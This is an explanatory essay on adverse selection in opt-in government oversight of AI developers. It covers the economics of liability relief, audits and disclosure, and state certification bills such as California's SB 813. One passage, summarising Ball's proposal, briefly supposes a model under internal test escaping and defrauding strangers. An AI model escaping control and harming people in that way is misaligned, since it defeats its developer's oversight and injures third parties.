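# Adverse selection in opt-in government oversight of AI developers

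## Voluntary oversight and the problem of who volunteers

Under opt-in government oversight, an AI developer lets officials test its models, or lets auditors and inspectors in, although no law requires it to. The US government relies heavily on such arrangements. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord with President Donald Trump at a White House lunch, promising internal safety controls and outside audits. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon also attended, but neither company signed (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*).

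The value of a voluntary oversight scheme depends on which companies join. A weak scheme can still do some good if the companies most likely to cause harm join it, while a strict one may do very little without them. Economists have studied this problem, which they call adverse selection, since 1970, mostly in markets for second-hand goods and insurance. Their analysis is useful for AI oversight, but it needs some changes first.

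### What the two sides exchange

An opt-in regime is an oversight scheme that binds only the developers that choose to enter it. Most of the companies governments hope to attract are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. A developer that enters gives up some of its privacy.

The main American example is a small centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name uses the vocabulary Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt on the day of the accord, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating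 ambition*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists among the centre's tasks voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

Voluntary agreements can give government evaluators extensive access to models. In May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators examine models before public release, and developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Because Microsoft takes part in this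 scheme, its missing signature on the accord, another American scheme, is poor evidence that it avoids scrutiny.

In return, a developer may get protection from lawsuits, exemption from other rules, or a lighter compliance burden, but not every scheme offers such relief. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order under which developers may give the government limited access to certain models for a short time before release. BBB National Programs, an American non-profit that runs industry self-regulation programmes, points out in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) that the order envisions no safe harbor process. A developer that takes part can hope for a better reputation with customers and investors, and for the goodwill of officials who hold other powers over it. Within days of the order, BBB National Programs recounts, concern about the cybersecurity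 implications of Anthropic's latest models led the government to take export-control action. A company deciding whether to volunteer knows that officials use such powers, so "voluntary" is partly a matter of degree.

Most legal relief weakens tort liability, the duty to compensate people harmed by one's carelessness or defective product. A safe harbor protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. Under a rebuttable presumption, which is weaker, a court assumes that the firm took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, spares a developer the work of complying with each state's rules. The value of any such relief depends on the law that would otherwise apply, so protection from lawsuits is worth little to a company that nobody could successfully sue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*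 (2025) makes a related point about insurers, which can regulate their customers' conduct only to the extent that those customers are liable.

### Used cars and insurance policies

Adverse selection occurs when the terms of a voluntary arrangement attract the participants its designer least wants, or repel those it most needs. The best-known account is the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which starts from the fact that the owner of a used car knows whether it is good and the buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, and many of them keep their cars. That lowers the average quality of the cars still on offer, so buyers will pay less, and more owners withdraw.

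Akerlof's model shows that adverse selection can stop trade entirely. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But if the price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, and the average quality of those cars is 0.5. A buyer values such a car at 0.75 and will not pay 1 for it. At any other price *p*, the average quality on offer is at most *p*/2, which a buyer values at no more than three quarters of *p*, so no cars are sold.

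Akerlof saw the same mechanism in medical insurance for people over 65. As the premium rises, the people who still buy are those increasingly sure that they will need treatment, so raising the price to match the risk increases the average risk of those insured. Akerlof also noted that insurers do some selecting themselves. Group insurance through an employer covers people healthy enough to hold a job, so cover is "least available to those who need it most". In a footnote, Akerlof quotes an insurance textbook saying that companies tend to take a second look at anyone who applies without having been approached by an agent. A regulator might reasonably take a second look at a developer that is eager to volunteer for oversight.

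Akerlof's car market has one price for everybody. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, asked what happens when insurers can vary the amount of cover as well as the price. In their model, customers know whether their own risk of an accident is high or low, but insurers cannot tell them apart. A single policy for everyone cannot last, because a rival can always draw away only the low-risk customers by offering slightly less cover at a better rate.

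A worked example makes the outcome clearer. Say that each customer has an income of 100 and may lose 75 of it in an accident, that the chance is one in two for the high-risk group and one in five for the low-risk group, and that a customer's satisfaction grows with the square root of income. High-risk customers buy full cover at the rate that fits them, for a premium of 37.5. Low-risk customers would like full cover at their own rate, which would cost 15, but if any insurer sold that policy the high-risk customers would buy it too and the insurer would lose money. The most cover that an insurer can sell at the cheap rate without drawing them in is just under 13, against a possible loss of 75. So the safe customers go mostly uninsured because the risky ones exist, and the risky ones gain nothing from it. (This holds if the high-risk group makes up at least about a sixth of the market. When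 there are too few of them, Rothschild and Stiglitz showed, the market may have no stable set of policies at all.)

An insurer that offers several policies can learn what it could not observe about customers from the policies they choose. A regulator could in principle do the same by offering developers more than one set of terms and watching which they take. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) calls this screening in its summary of the work for which Akerlof, Joseph Stiglitz and Michael Spence shared that year's economics prize. Spence studied the reverse case, in which the informed party acts first and takes a visible, costly step to prove its quality. For instance, a firm may pay dividends despite the extra tax to show that it is profitable. A careful AI developer may invite auditors in for a similar reason. If so, the result could be advantageous selection, in which safer parties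 are more likely to enter.

Adverse selection concerns who joins a scheme. People often confuse it with moral hazard, in which participants take less care after joining because the scheme now bears part of the cost of harm. Akerlof separated the two in a footnote, remarking that Kenneth Arrow's earlier work on medical care had emphasised moral hazard. A developer that always skimped on testing and joins a scheme to escape lawsuits is a case of adverse selection, while one that tested thoroughly until it had a safe harbor and then cut its testing budget is a case of moral hazard. A regulator who finds that participants cause more accidents than outsiders cannot tell from that alone which of the two is at work. Better screening of applicants would help with adverse selection but not with moral hazard, which calls for monitoring after they join.

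Free riding, by contrast, means staying out while benefiting from the good reputation or political calm that participants work to create. Akerlof's paper also explains this logic. Where buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group and only slightly to the seller who provided it. If an accord among six companies persuades Congress to leave the industry alone, companies that did not sign benefit too. A free rider may be a careful company that sees no reason to accept oversight when it gets the benefits anyway.

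### Two worries that pull apart

The account of adverse selection in insurance does not apply unchanged to opt-in oversight. An insurance buyer pays money for cover, whereas a developer that opts in accepts scrutiny in exchange for relief, and both the burden of the scrutiny and the value of the relief vary with how risky the developer is.

Legal relief, like insurance, is worth more to those who expect to need it. A developer that expects lawsuits gains more from a safe harbor than one that expects none, so relief on its own attracts the companies most likely to do harm. Scrutiny on its own repels the companies that most need it, because it is a greater burden to those with much to hide or fix. An outside test takes up some of a careful developer's staff time, but a careless developer may have to delay a product, rebuild its safeguards or explain to officials what it knew. A developer that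 knows its model has serious flaws will join a scheme that offers broad immunity for filling in a questionnaire, and avoid one that requires intrusive tests and offers nothing in return. When the relief and the scrutiny are both substantial, its choice depends on whether the benefit of the relief outweighs the burden of the scrutiny.

The first of two separate worries is that firms volunteer mainly for legal protection. That motive does no harm in itself, since a company that submits to real tests only because it fears lawsuits has still been tested. The harm comes when the legal protection outweighs the benefit of the oversight, because injured people lose a remedy and the company loses a reason to take care. Critics who think liability is the main thing keeping companies careful will find this worry the more serious. One of them is Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who responded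 to the September accord by calling for "robust legal liability" and regulation (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord grants no legal protection, so Pascal was objecting to promises in place of law.

The second worry is that the riskiest developers stay out. The participation rate can therefore mislead, and a better measure is risk coverage, the share of total expected harm that comes from developers in the scheme. If five of six developers join and the sixth accounts for half the expected harm, participation is 83 per cent but risk coverage is 50 per cent. Nobody can measure expected harm from AI this precisely, but the gap between the two figures does not depend on an exact estimate.

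The September accord is weak evidence on either worry. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the signers were already taking some of its steps or had previously promised to, as one would expect if the companies that join a scheme are those that find it easy to comply with. But the accord had no penalties and at first no timeline, so joining was easy for every company, and whether a company signed reveals little about its safety.

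Fixing one of these problems tends to worsen the other. A government that tightens its tests to keep out protection-seekers gives risky developers another reason to stay away, and if it then adds relief to draw them back, it makes the scheme more attractive to protection-seekers. "Advantageous" selection, in which safer developers are more likely to enter, is good for whoever bears the cost of the relief, because few claims will arise, but bad for an agency meant to watch dangerous models, because those models are outside the scheme.

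Opt-in oversight also differs from the insurance model in other ways. An insurer that attracts too many bad risks loses money and has to change its terms or leave the market. A government that grants immunity to the wrong companies loses no money, since the losses fall on people who can no longer sue, and the mistake can last for years. The theory also assumes that customers know their own probability of an accident, which AI developers may not. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. Such a developer sees little to gain from liability relief and little to fear from testing, and its decision to enter may have nothing to do with how dangerous it is. Rothschild and Stiglitz restricted their model to risks that an insurer can spread over many customers, which excludes nuclear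 war, floods and plague, and the worst harms that people fear from AI resemble these.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* also describes AI developers as partly judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay the full damages a court might award and so are little deterred by lawsuits. Liability relief therefore gives them less reason to volunteer for oversight. A start-up with a few million dollars would lose no more from a billion-dollar verdict than from a fifty-million-dollar one, so it will not accept much inspection to avoid the larger verdict. The first worry therefore applies mainly to companies with enough money to be worth suing, and some very risky developers may have too little money for legal protection to attract them.

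Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because their trained parameters are public, so anyone can run or alter them and the developer cannot recall them. CAISSI can test these models without anyone's agreement, and it has assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both from Chinese companies. However, it can do so only once a model is in circulation, so the results can warn users but cannot delay the release.

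The standard remedy for adverse selection is to make participation compulsory, so that nobody can opt out. Akerlof used this reasoning to support Medicare, the US public insurance programme for the elderly, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* uses it to support compulsory insurance for AI developers. The equivalent in oversight is a set of minimum duties for every developer, whether or not it joins the voluntary scheme. However, a government can enforce these duties only on companies within its reach, which may not include a foreign laboratory that publishes its model weights online.

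## How a developer decides whether to enter

A developer that treats opt-in oversight as a business decision will enter when it expects to gain more than it pays. An inequality sets out the comparison, with every amount counted per year. The developer enters if

*s* · *p* · min(*H*, *A*) + *r* > *c* + *g* + *d*

The left side holds the gains from joining. In a given year, the developer has a chance *p* of causing a harm of size *H*. A court can reach assets worth *A*, so the most the developer can lose is the smaller of *H* and *A*, and its expected legal bill is *p* × min(*H*, *A*). The scheme removes a share *s* of that bill. This share is 1 under complete immunity, 0 where a scheme offers no legal relief, and somewhere in between under a rebuttable presumption, because some plaintiffs will still prove their case. The other gain, *r*, is reputation and goodwill, meaning the better treatment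 that customers, investors and officials give only to members. It excludes calmer politics for the whole industry, which a company enjoys whether or not it joins.

The right side contains the costs. The fixed cost of taking part, *c*, covers fees, paperwork and staff time, and is the same for careful and careless companies. The cost of reaching the scheme's standard, *g*, is small for a company that is already close to it. The last cost, *d*, comes from what inspectors may learn, since their findings could help a plaintiff, reach a rival or lead an official to delay a release.

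A company can keep *d* low by knowing less about its own products. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the economics of disclosure, describes models in which a duty to disclose discourages sellers from gathering information. A drug company that must publish everything it finds about side effects may run fewer studies of them. An AI developer that must show inspectors every internal test has the same reason to run fewer tests.

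Insurance could cover part of a developer's liability and so make liability relief less attractive, but it covers little of the largest harms. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim. A developer with money therefore bears most of its catastrophic liability itself.

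### Companies that cannot pay

The term min(*H*, *A*) reflects the problem Shavell (1986) analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. Shavell concluded that a company whose liabilities could exceed its assets takes up dangerous activities too readily. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would never have to pay those billions. He also concluded that the utility may spend too little on running the plant safely.

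The severity of this problem depends on the legal rule. Suppose $1.5 million a year of precautions would cut a start-up's yearly chance of an accident large enough to bankrupt it from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. The precautions then save the start-up an average of 4 per cent of its assets a year, so they are worth buying only if it has more than $37.5 million. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing. The precautions then save 5 per cent, so they are worth buying if it has more than $30 million. A start-up with $20 million would skip them under either rule. Shavell proved that, in general, companies start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, that level is also below the harm they might cause.

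Shavell also showed that such companies have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys cover for the whole $100,000, 70% of the premium pays for losses he would never have borne. Legal relief is worth little to such companies for the same reason. If an agency valued immunity from a $1 billion claim at $1 billion, it would overestimate the immunity's value to a start-up with $20 million by a factor of 50.

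Some economists also find the opposite effect. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006) note in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* that a court cannot take money a company has already spent on precautions, so a company near insolvency may find precautions cheap and buy too many of them. This matters less for AI catastrophes because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out, the effect applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, and it fades as accidents become rarer.

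According to the same article, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. A liability that size would plausibly bankrupt many of the frontier start-ups, and the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors put in more money. The article's figures come from 2025, and both companies have grown enormously since. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts their combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026.

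The article also argues that counting only current assets is too crude, because a company that goes bankrupt also loses its future profits, and its founders lose things they value more than money. It argues that if the law made OpenAI and xAI hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident, Sam Altman and Elon Musk probably would not behave much differently. If so, *A* should include whatever the owners would hate to lose, and relief is worth somewhat more to a promising start-up than its bank balance implies.

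### Five developers and one scheme

A worked example shows which developers a scheme attracts. Suppose five developers could each cause a harm of $1 billion, and a scheme removes 80 per cent of liability but costs $3 million a year to take part in. The example ignores reputation and the risk of awkward findings for now. The developers differ in how likely they are to cause the harm, how much a court could take from them, and what meeting the standard would cost them.

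| Developer | Yearly chance of harm | Assets a court can reach | Expected harm | Value of relief | Cost of entry (*c* + *g*) | Enters? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful large lab | 1% | over $1bn | $10m | $8m | $3m + $2m | Yes |
| Careless large lab | 5% | over $1bn | $50m | $40m | $3m + $20m | Yes |
| Start-up | 5% | $20m | $50m | $0.8m | $3m + $1.5m | No |
| Foreign lab beyond the courts | 5% | nil | $50m | nil | $3m + $10m | No |
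| Open-weight lab | 3% | over $1bn | $30m | $24m | $3m + $60m | No |

Only the two large labs enter. They account for $60 million of the $190 million of expected harm, so risk coverage is about 32 per cent. The start-up and the foreign lab are as dangerous as the careless large lab, but legal protection is worth almost nothing to them. The open-weight lab would like the protection but cannot afford to meet the standard, which costs it more because it cannot add safeguards to a model that other people are already running.

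If the auditors are so lax that nobody has to change anything, *g* is zero. The careless lab then gets $40 million of protection for $3 million. The open-weight lab joins too, since its $24 million of protection now costs only $3 million. No developer is any safer, although the rise in risk coverage to 47 per cent would look like success in an agency's annual report. People who suffer harm lose $72 million a year in expected compensation.

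If the agency instead adopts a demanding standard that would cost the careless lab $45 million, the lab's total cost of joining would be $48 million. That exceeds the $40 million of relief, so the lab stays out. Risk coverage then falls to about 5 per cent, and even that depends on the careful lab, which will leave if the tougher standard costs it more than $5 million.

The relief the agency offers limits how much it can ask of a lab. Under the original terms, it can demand changes worth up to $37 million a year from the careless lab before that lab leaves. Complete immunity would raise the limit to $47 million, enough for the careless lab to accept the demanding standard, but the people it harms could then recover nothing. If the scheme removes 48 per cent of liability instead of 80, the careful lab drops out because its protection is worth $4.8 million and joining costs $5 million, while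 the careless lab stays for protection worth $24 million. As long as relief is the only reward and nothing penalises staying out, the agency has to choose between weak oversight of the careless lab, no oversight of it, and stronger oversight that reduces victims' rights.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows any real developer's yearly chance of causing a billion-dollar harm. Different numbers would change which developers join. Two of the simplifications also affect who joins.

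One assumption is that every harm leads to a successful lawsuit. Under a negligence rule with perfect courts, the careful lab would win every case, so a safe harbor would add nothing. It would stay out, the careless lab would be the scheme's only member, and coverage would be 26 per cent. Real courts make mistakes, and even a careful company pays lawyers, so the protection is worth something to it. But the better courts are at telling careful companies from careless ones, the more likely it is that a safe harbor will appeal only to careless ones.

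The example also does not explain why the careless lab is careless. If meeting the standard would cut its chance of causing harm from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the lab could spend the $20 million without joining anything and save $40 million in expected liability. Since it has not, either the standard reduces risk by less than that, or the lab does not weigh spending against expected liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* supports the second explanation. Preventing a rare disaster wins a developer few customers, and a start-up under pressure to show rapid growth has trouble investing in anything that pays off late. According to the article, such distortions matter more than inability to pay. A company that already ignores a $40 million saving may also ignore legal relief worth $40 million.

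### When the cautious are keener to join

Insurers have sometimes found that the people who buy cover are safer than average. *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets* (de Meza and Webb, 2001) explains this by differences in temperament. People who worry about risk are more likely both to take precautions, such as locking their doors, and to buy insurance. In the paper's model, some reckless people still buy insurance because the many cautious customers keep the premium low. A tax on insurance then drives the reckless out of the market and can leave everyone better off.

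Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, found this pattern in American long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes. They used a survey in which elderly people, aged 78 on average in 1995, estimated how likely they were to move to a nursing home within five years. The average answer was 18 per cent, and 16 per cent did move. People who gave higher answers were more likely to have insurance and more likely to enter a home, even after Finkelstein and McGarry controlled for everything that insurers knew about them, which is textbook adverse selection. Yet the insured as a group were no more likely to enter a nursing home than the uninsured. This seems to be because wealthier people and more cautious ones, judged by whether they wore seat belts and sought preventive health care, also bought more insurance but needed less care, which offset the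 higher risk of the other buyers.

Given this finding, judging a scheme by its average member can be misleading. Even if members of a voluntary regime have the same accident record as outsiders, the regime may have attracted both the most conscientious developers and those with the most to hide from a court.

For AI developers, caution could appear in the entry condition as a larger *r*, because a cautious management may value the good opinion of officials, or as a smaller *d*, because it has less to fear from inspection. In the five-firm example, relief is worth $32 million a year more to the careless large lab than to the careful one, while the standard costs the careless lab only $18 million more. The careless lab will therefore have the stronger incentive to enter unless the careful lab gains at least $14 million more from its reputation or its lower risk from inspection.

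If membership brought no legal relief but earned each developer $6 million a year in goodwill, the careful large lab would join, and so would the start-up, which needs to spend only $1.5 million to reach the standard. The careless large lab would stay out because $6 million does not cover its $23 million of costs. Risk coverage would again be 32 per cent, but the members would now be the developers that can reach the standard cheaply, and nobody would lose the right to sue. In practice, a little-known start-up might earn much less goodwill than a famous company, in which case only the careful lab would join.

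The effect of an entry fee also depends on which kind of selection is present. In de Meza and Webb's market, a tax on insurance drives out reckless buyers. In the example, with relief restored, raising the fixed cost from $3 million to $7 million drives out the careful lab and keeps the careless one. An agency would need some idea of its applicants' motives to know whether a fee would improve the mix.

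The developer, not the regulator, estimates the *p* in the entry condition, so an overconfident company may stay out. If the careless lab believes that its yearly chance of causing the harm is below about 2.9 per cent, it will not join, although the true figure is 5 per cent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that overconfidence will be common in a young industry full of start-ups. The companies inside the scheme would then be safer on average than those outside.

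### Silence as bad news

Another argument implies that almost every company will submit to scrutiny without any reward from the government. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. Customers know that the seller has counted the apples, and he may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. If he says nothing, customers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have gained by saying so. If he says that there are at least six, they should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Customers therefore assume the worst that is consistent with what he has said, so the seller does best to state the true number.

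Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for what he called games of persuasion, with a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example. He explicitly required that communication be costless and that the decision-maker be able to tell when the other party is withholding information. Under those conditions, the decision-maker's best policy is extreme scepticism, and the firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

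Economists call the process unravelling, because it starts with the best company and works downwards. Suppose five developers would earn $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million a year if customers could see how safe each one was. While all of them stay silent, customers treat each as average and each earns $30 million. The safest can earn $50 million by letting auditors in. Customers then treat the remaining four as worth $25 million each, so the second-safest gains by letting auditors in too. This continues until only the least safe developer is silent, and customers know it is the least safe. Good sellers also drag down the average in Akerlof's used-car market, but they do it by leaving, which makes the market collapse instead of pushing the remaining sellers to disclose.

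If disclosure costs money, the process stops partway. Suppose an audit costs $7 million. The three safest developers still come forward. The fourth would earn $13 million after paying for the audit and $15 million by staying silent alongside the worst, so it stays silent. In general, only sellers above some level of quality disclose when disclosure has a cost, a result Dranove and Jin trace to Grossman and Hart and to Boyan Jovanovic.

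Reputation, *r*, is partly the gap between how outsiders regard a member and how they regard a company that stays out, and unravelling widens this gap as more companies join. A late joiner may enter simply because its absence has become conspicuous. Generous legal protection can weaken this pressure. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a company joined out of confidence in its models or fear of lawsuits, so membership is weaker evidence of its safety.

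In Grossman's analysis of warranties, where buyers cannot check quality but can see whether a product breaks, the seller of a good product will offer a full warranty, and buyers will take anything less as a sign that the seller is hiding something. Liability works somewhat like a warranty that the law imposes. On this reasoning, a developer that asks for protection from lawsuits over its own model gives people grounds to doubt the model. The comparison is loose, though, because the people an AI system injures may never have bought it or had a chance to refuse the terms.

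### Does unravelling apply to AI developers?

Unravelling is often incomplete in practice. Restaurants, for instance, usually did not show customers their hygiene reports until a law required it. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the unravelling result. Several probably fail for frontier AI, starting with the assumption that disclosure costs nothing. In the entry condition, *c* and *d* are both costs of disclosure, and *d* is larger for a developer with something to hide. The companies an inspector would most want to examine are therefore the most likely to be below the point where unravelling stops.

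The argument also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. A developer may be good at preventing misuse in biology and poor at securing its model weights. There is no agreed way to combine the two into one score, so a developer can disclose its strengths and leave out the rest. Dranove and Jin cite work showing that an unclear certification standard can itself prevent full disclosure.

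Sellers in the theory know the quality of what they sell, as Grossman's apple seller does. AI developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they do not know how likely those models are to cause a catastrophe. A company may therefore stay silent because it has nothing reliable to report, and one with bad results can pass for one with none. A small company may also lack the staff for an audit, and a foreign one may distrust the government that runs it. Outsiders who consider these possibilities cannot assume the worst about every company that stays out.

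Buyers must also be willing to pay for safety improvements. They often are for ordinary faults, which is why developers work hard to stop chatbots from inventing facts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* contrasts accidents that hurt customers with catastrophes that mostly hurt other people. A bank choosing an AI model has little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon. Commercial pressure to disclose is therefore weak for the risks that governments worry about most, and *r* depends mainly on officials and investors.

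The assumption about sceptical audiences holds better, at least for governments. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which one player decided whether to disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and without repeated feedback many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The public resembles those receivers, but an agency that deals with the same few companies year after year does get feedback, and it can easily list those that have not signed up. This meets Milgrom's condition that the decision-maker can detect withholding, but only for membership. If the companies' test results stay confidential, customers and legislators can see that a company joined but not how it did on the tests.

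Even safe developers may have reasons to keep quiet. Dranove and Jin describe how cigarette makers avoided disclosing long-term harm even when their own brand was less harmful than others, because the information would have put people off smoking altogether. A careful AI developer may likewise fear that publishing frightening test results would turn the public against the whole industry, even if its own results were better than its competitors'. Dranove and Jin also cite a model in which a seller withholds a good result for fear of having to disclose a worse one later. A frontier developer expects its next model to be more capable and perhaps more dangerous, so this fear may weigh heavily on a company deciding whether to accept several years of inspection.

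## Proposals to trade legal protection for oversight, and who backs them

Since 2025, legislators, policy researchers and OpenAI have proposed rewarding developers that accept oversight, usually with protection from lawsuits. Some proposals require a yearly outside audit, while others require only documents that the developer writes itself. The proposals also differ in the kinds of lawsuit they cover, which gives some evidence of what developers fear.

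### Ball's private regulators

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the most detailed proposal. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, an American AI-policy organisation, and at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. Under his plan, a legislature would set up a commission to license private standards bodies that had technical and legal expertise and were independent of the industry. A developer could then choose one of these bodies to audit it every year and certify that it met published safety and security standards. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. Someone defrauded with the help of a certified company's model, for example, could sue the fraudster but not the company.

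The immunity would cover ordinary carelessness in preventing misuse. Victims could still sue a developer for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or over its own use of its models, as when a model under internal test escapes and starts defrauding strangers. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes would also continue. The immunity is worth most to developers that a court would find careless, or that fear a court might wrongly find them careless.

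A certifier could withdraw protection from a developer that broke its rules. The commission could also revoke the certifier's licence, for instance if the certifier had ignored violations, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, since a disaster caused by one client could expose all the others to lawsuits.

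The strength of this deterrent depends on how long a developer stays unprotected. In the five-developer example, a certifier that demanded nothing would save the careless large lab $20 million a year, while losing protection would cost it $40 million a year. If revocation left the lab unprotected for one year, the threat would outweigh the saving only if the annual chance of revocation were above 50 per cent. If it left the lab unprotected for five years, the chance would need to be above only 10 per cent. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that covered most of the industry. Still, a careful company would have a reason to avoid sharing a certifier with reckless ones. Developers might therefore sort themselves among certifiers, and outsiders could learn something about a company from its choice.

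Ball names *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as one of his main inspirations. In their version, companies must choose one of the licensed regulators. Ball made participation optional, so his version needs a reward to attract companies and can suffer from adverse selection.

### Does a market test measure safety?

Ball wants to let companies choose between certification and ordinary lawsuits, as "a kind of market test" of some people's belief that lawsuits reduce harm more effectively and with less bureaucracy. But the companies' choices would show only which system is cheaper for them. Much of what a company saves on lawsuits is money that injured people fail to recover, and those people have no say in the choice. By this test, the five-developer scheme with lax auditors would have counted as better than the courts, although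 it made nobody safer.

Ball also mentions that, once enough data existed, lawmakers could set each certifier targets that come closer to measuring safety, such as a limit on injuries traced to models from the companies it covers. They would still have to compare those companies' records before and after certification, because a certifier whose clients were already careful would have a good record even if it made none of them safer.

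Ball also considers weaker protection. Immunity could apply only up to a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, with a rebuttable presumption or no protection above it. Or a rebuttable presumption could replace immunity for every tort claim. Ball concedes that weaker protection might lead some companies not to take part. But he also expects certification to help developers sell to corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, and thinks this reputational reward may matter far more to them than a government fine would. If so, a modest presumption should be enough to keep careful companies in, and the companies that left would presumably be those that had joined mainly for immunity.

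### California keeps the certifiers and drops the shield

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced a version of this idea in California in February 2025. His bill, SB 813, was promoted by an outside group, Fathom, as its sponsor. The state's Attorney General would designate private certifiers of AI models and applications. Under the March 2025 version, anyone sued for personal injury or property damage could escape liability, except for intentional misconduct, by showing that the product was certified at the time of the injury. This protection was much broader than Ball's, because it covered ordinary use as well as misuse, and companies that deployed AI as well as those that built it.

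The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called the bill's legal protection near total immunity. Its example was a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and sends its cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from that company or the software's developer. The analysis also warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, since a company unaware of a danger could hardly have caused harm on purpose.

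Fathom, the bill's main promoter, stood to gain from it as a certifier. It told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations with the expertise to become certifiers. Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the bill's legal shield. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill for other reasons, including vague criteria and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. No frontier developer appeared by name on either side.

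In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence that the court accepted. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, but the Senate's appropriations committee held it back in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said that autumn that a new version would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

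By June 2026 the bill no longer contained any legal protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and no developer has to hire one. If someone sues, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California had taken a similar position before the Senate committee in 2025, when they opposed the shield, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company had met sound safety standards without a new rule.

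Even a rule this weak may help a careful developer more than a careless one. Once a company tells a jury about its audit, the plaintiff will want to know what the auditors found, and a bad report will support the plaintiff's case instead of the company's defence.

The bill's supporters changed along with its terms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists Children Now, Oakland Privacy and the Alliance for Secure AI among the supporters in July. TechNet was still opposed, and the Chamber of Commerce would drop its opposition only if the author amended the bill. TechNet had thus opposed the bill both when it offered near-total immunity and when it offered none, although the original immunity would also have covered companies that deployed AI. It seems to have disliked a new state certification system more than it valued the protection.

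### Verification bills in other states

Ohio's HB 628, which the legislature received in December 2025, would have the Attorney General license private verifiers that developers could choose whether to use. Maisva (2026) explains in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* that a company would have a presumption against liability if a verifier had approved its product and the injury came from a risk that the verifier had checked.

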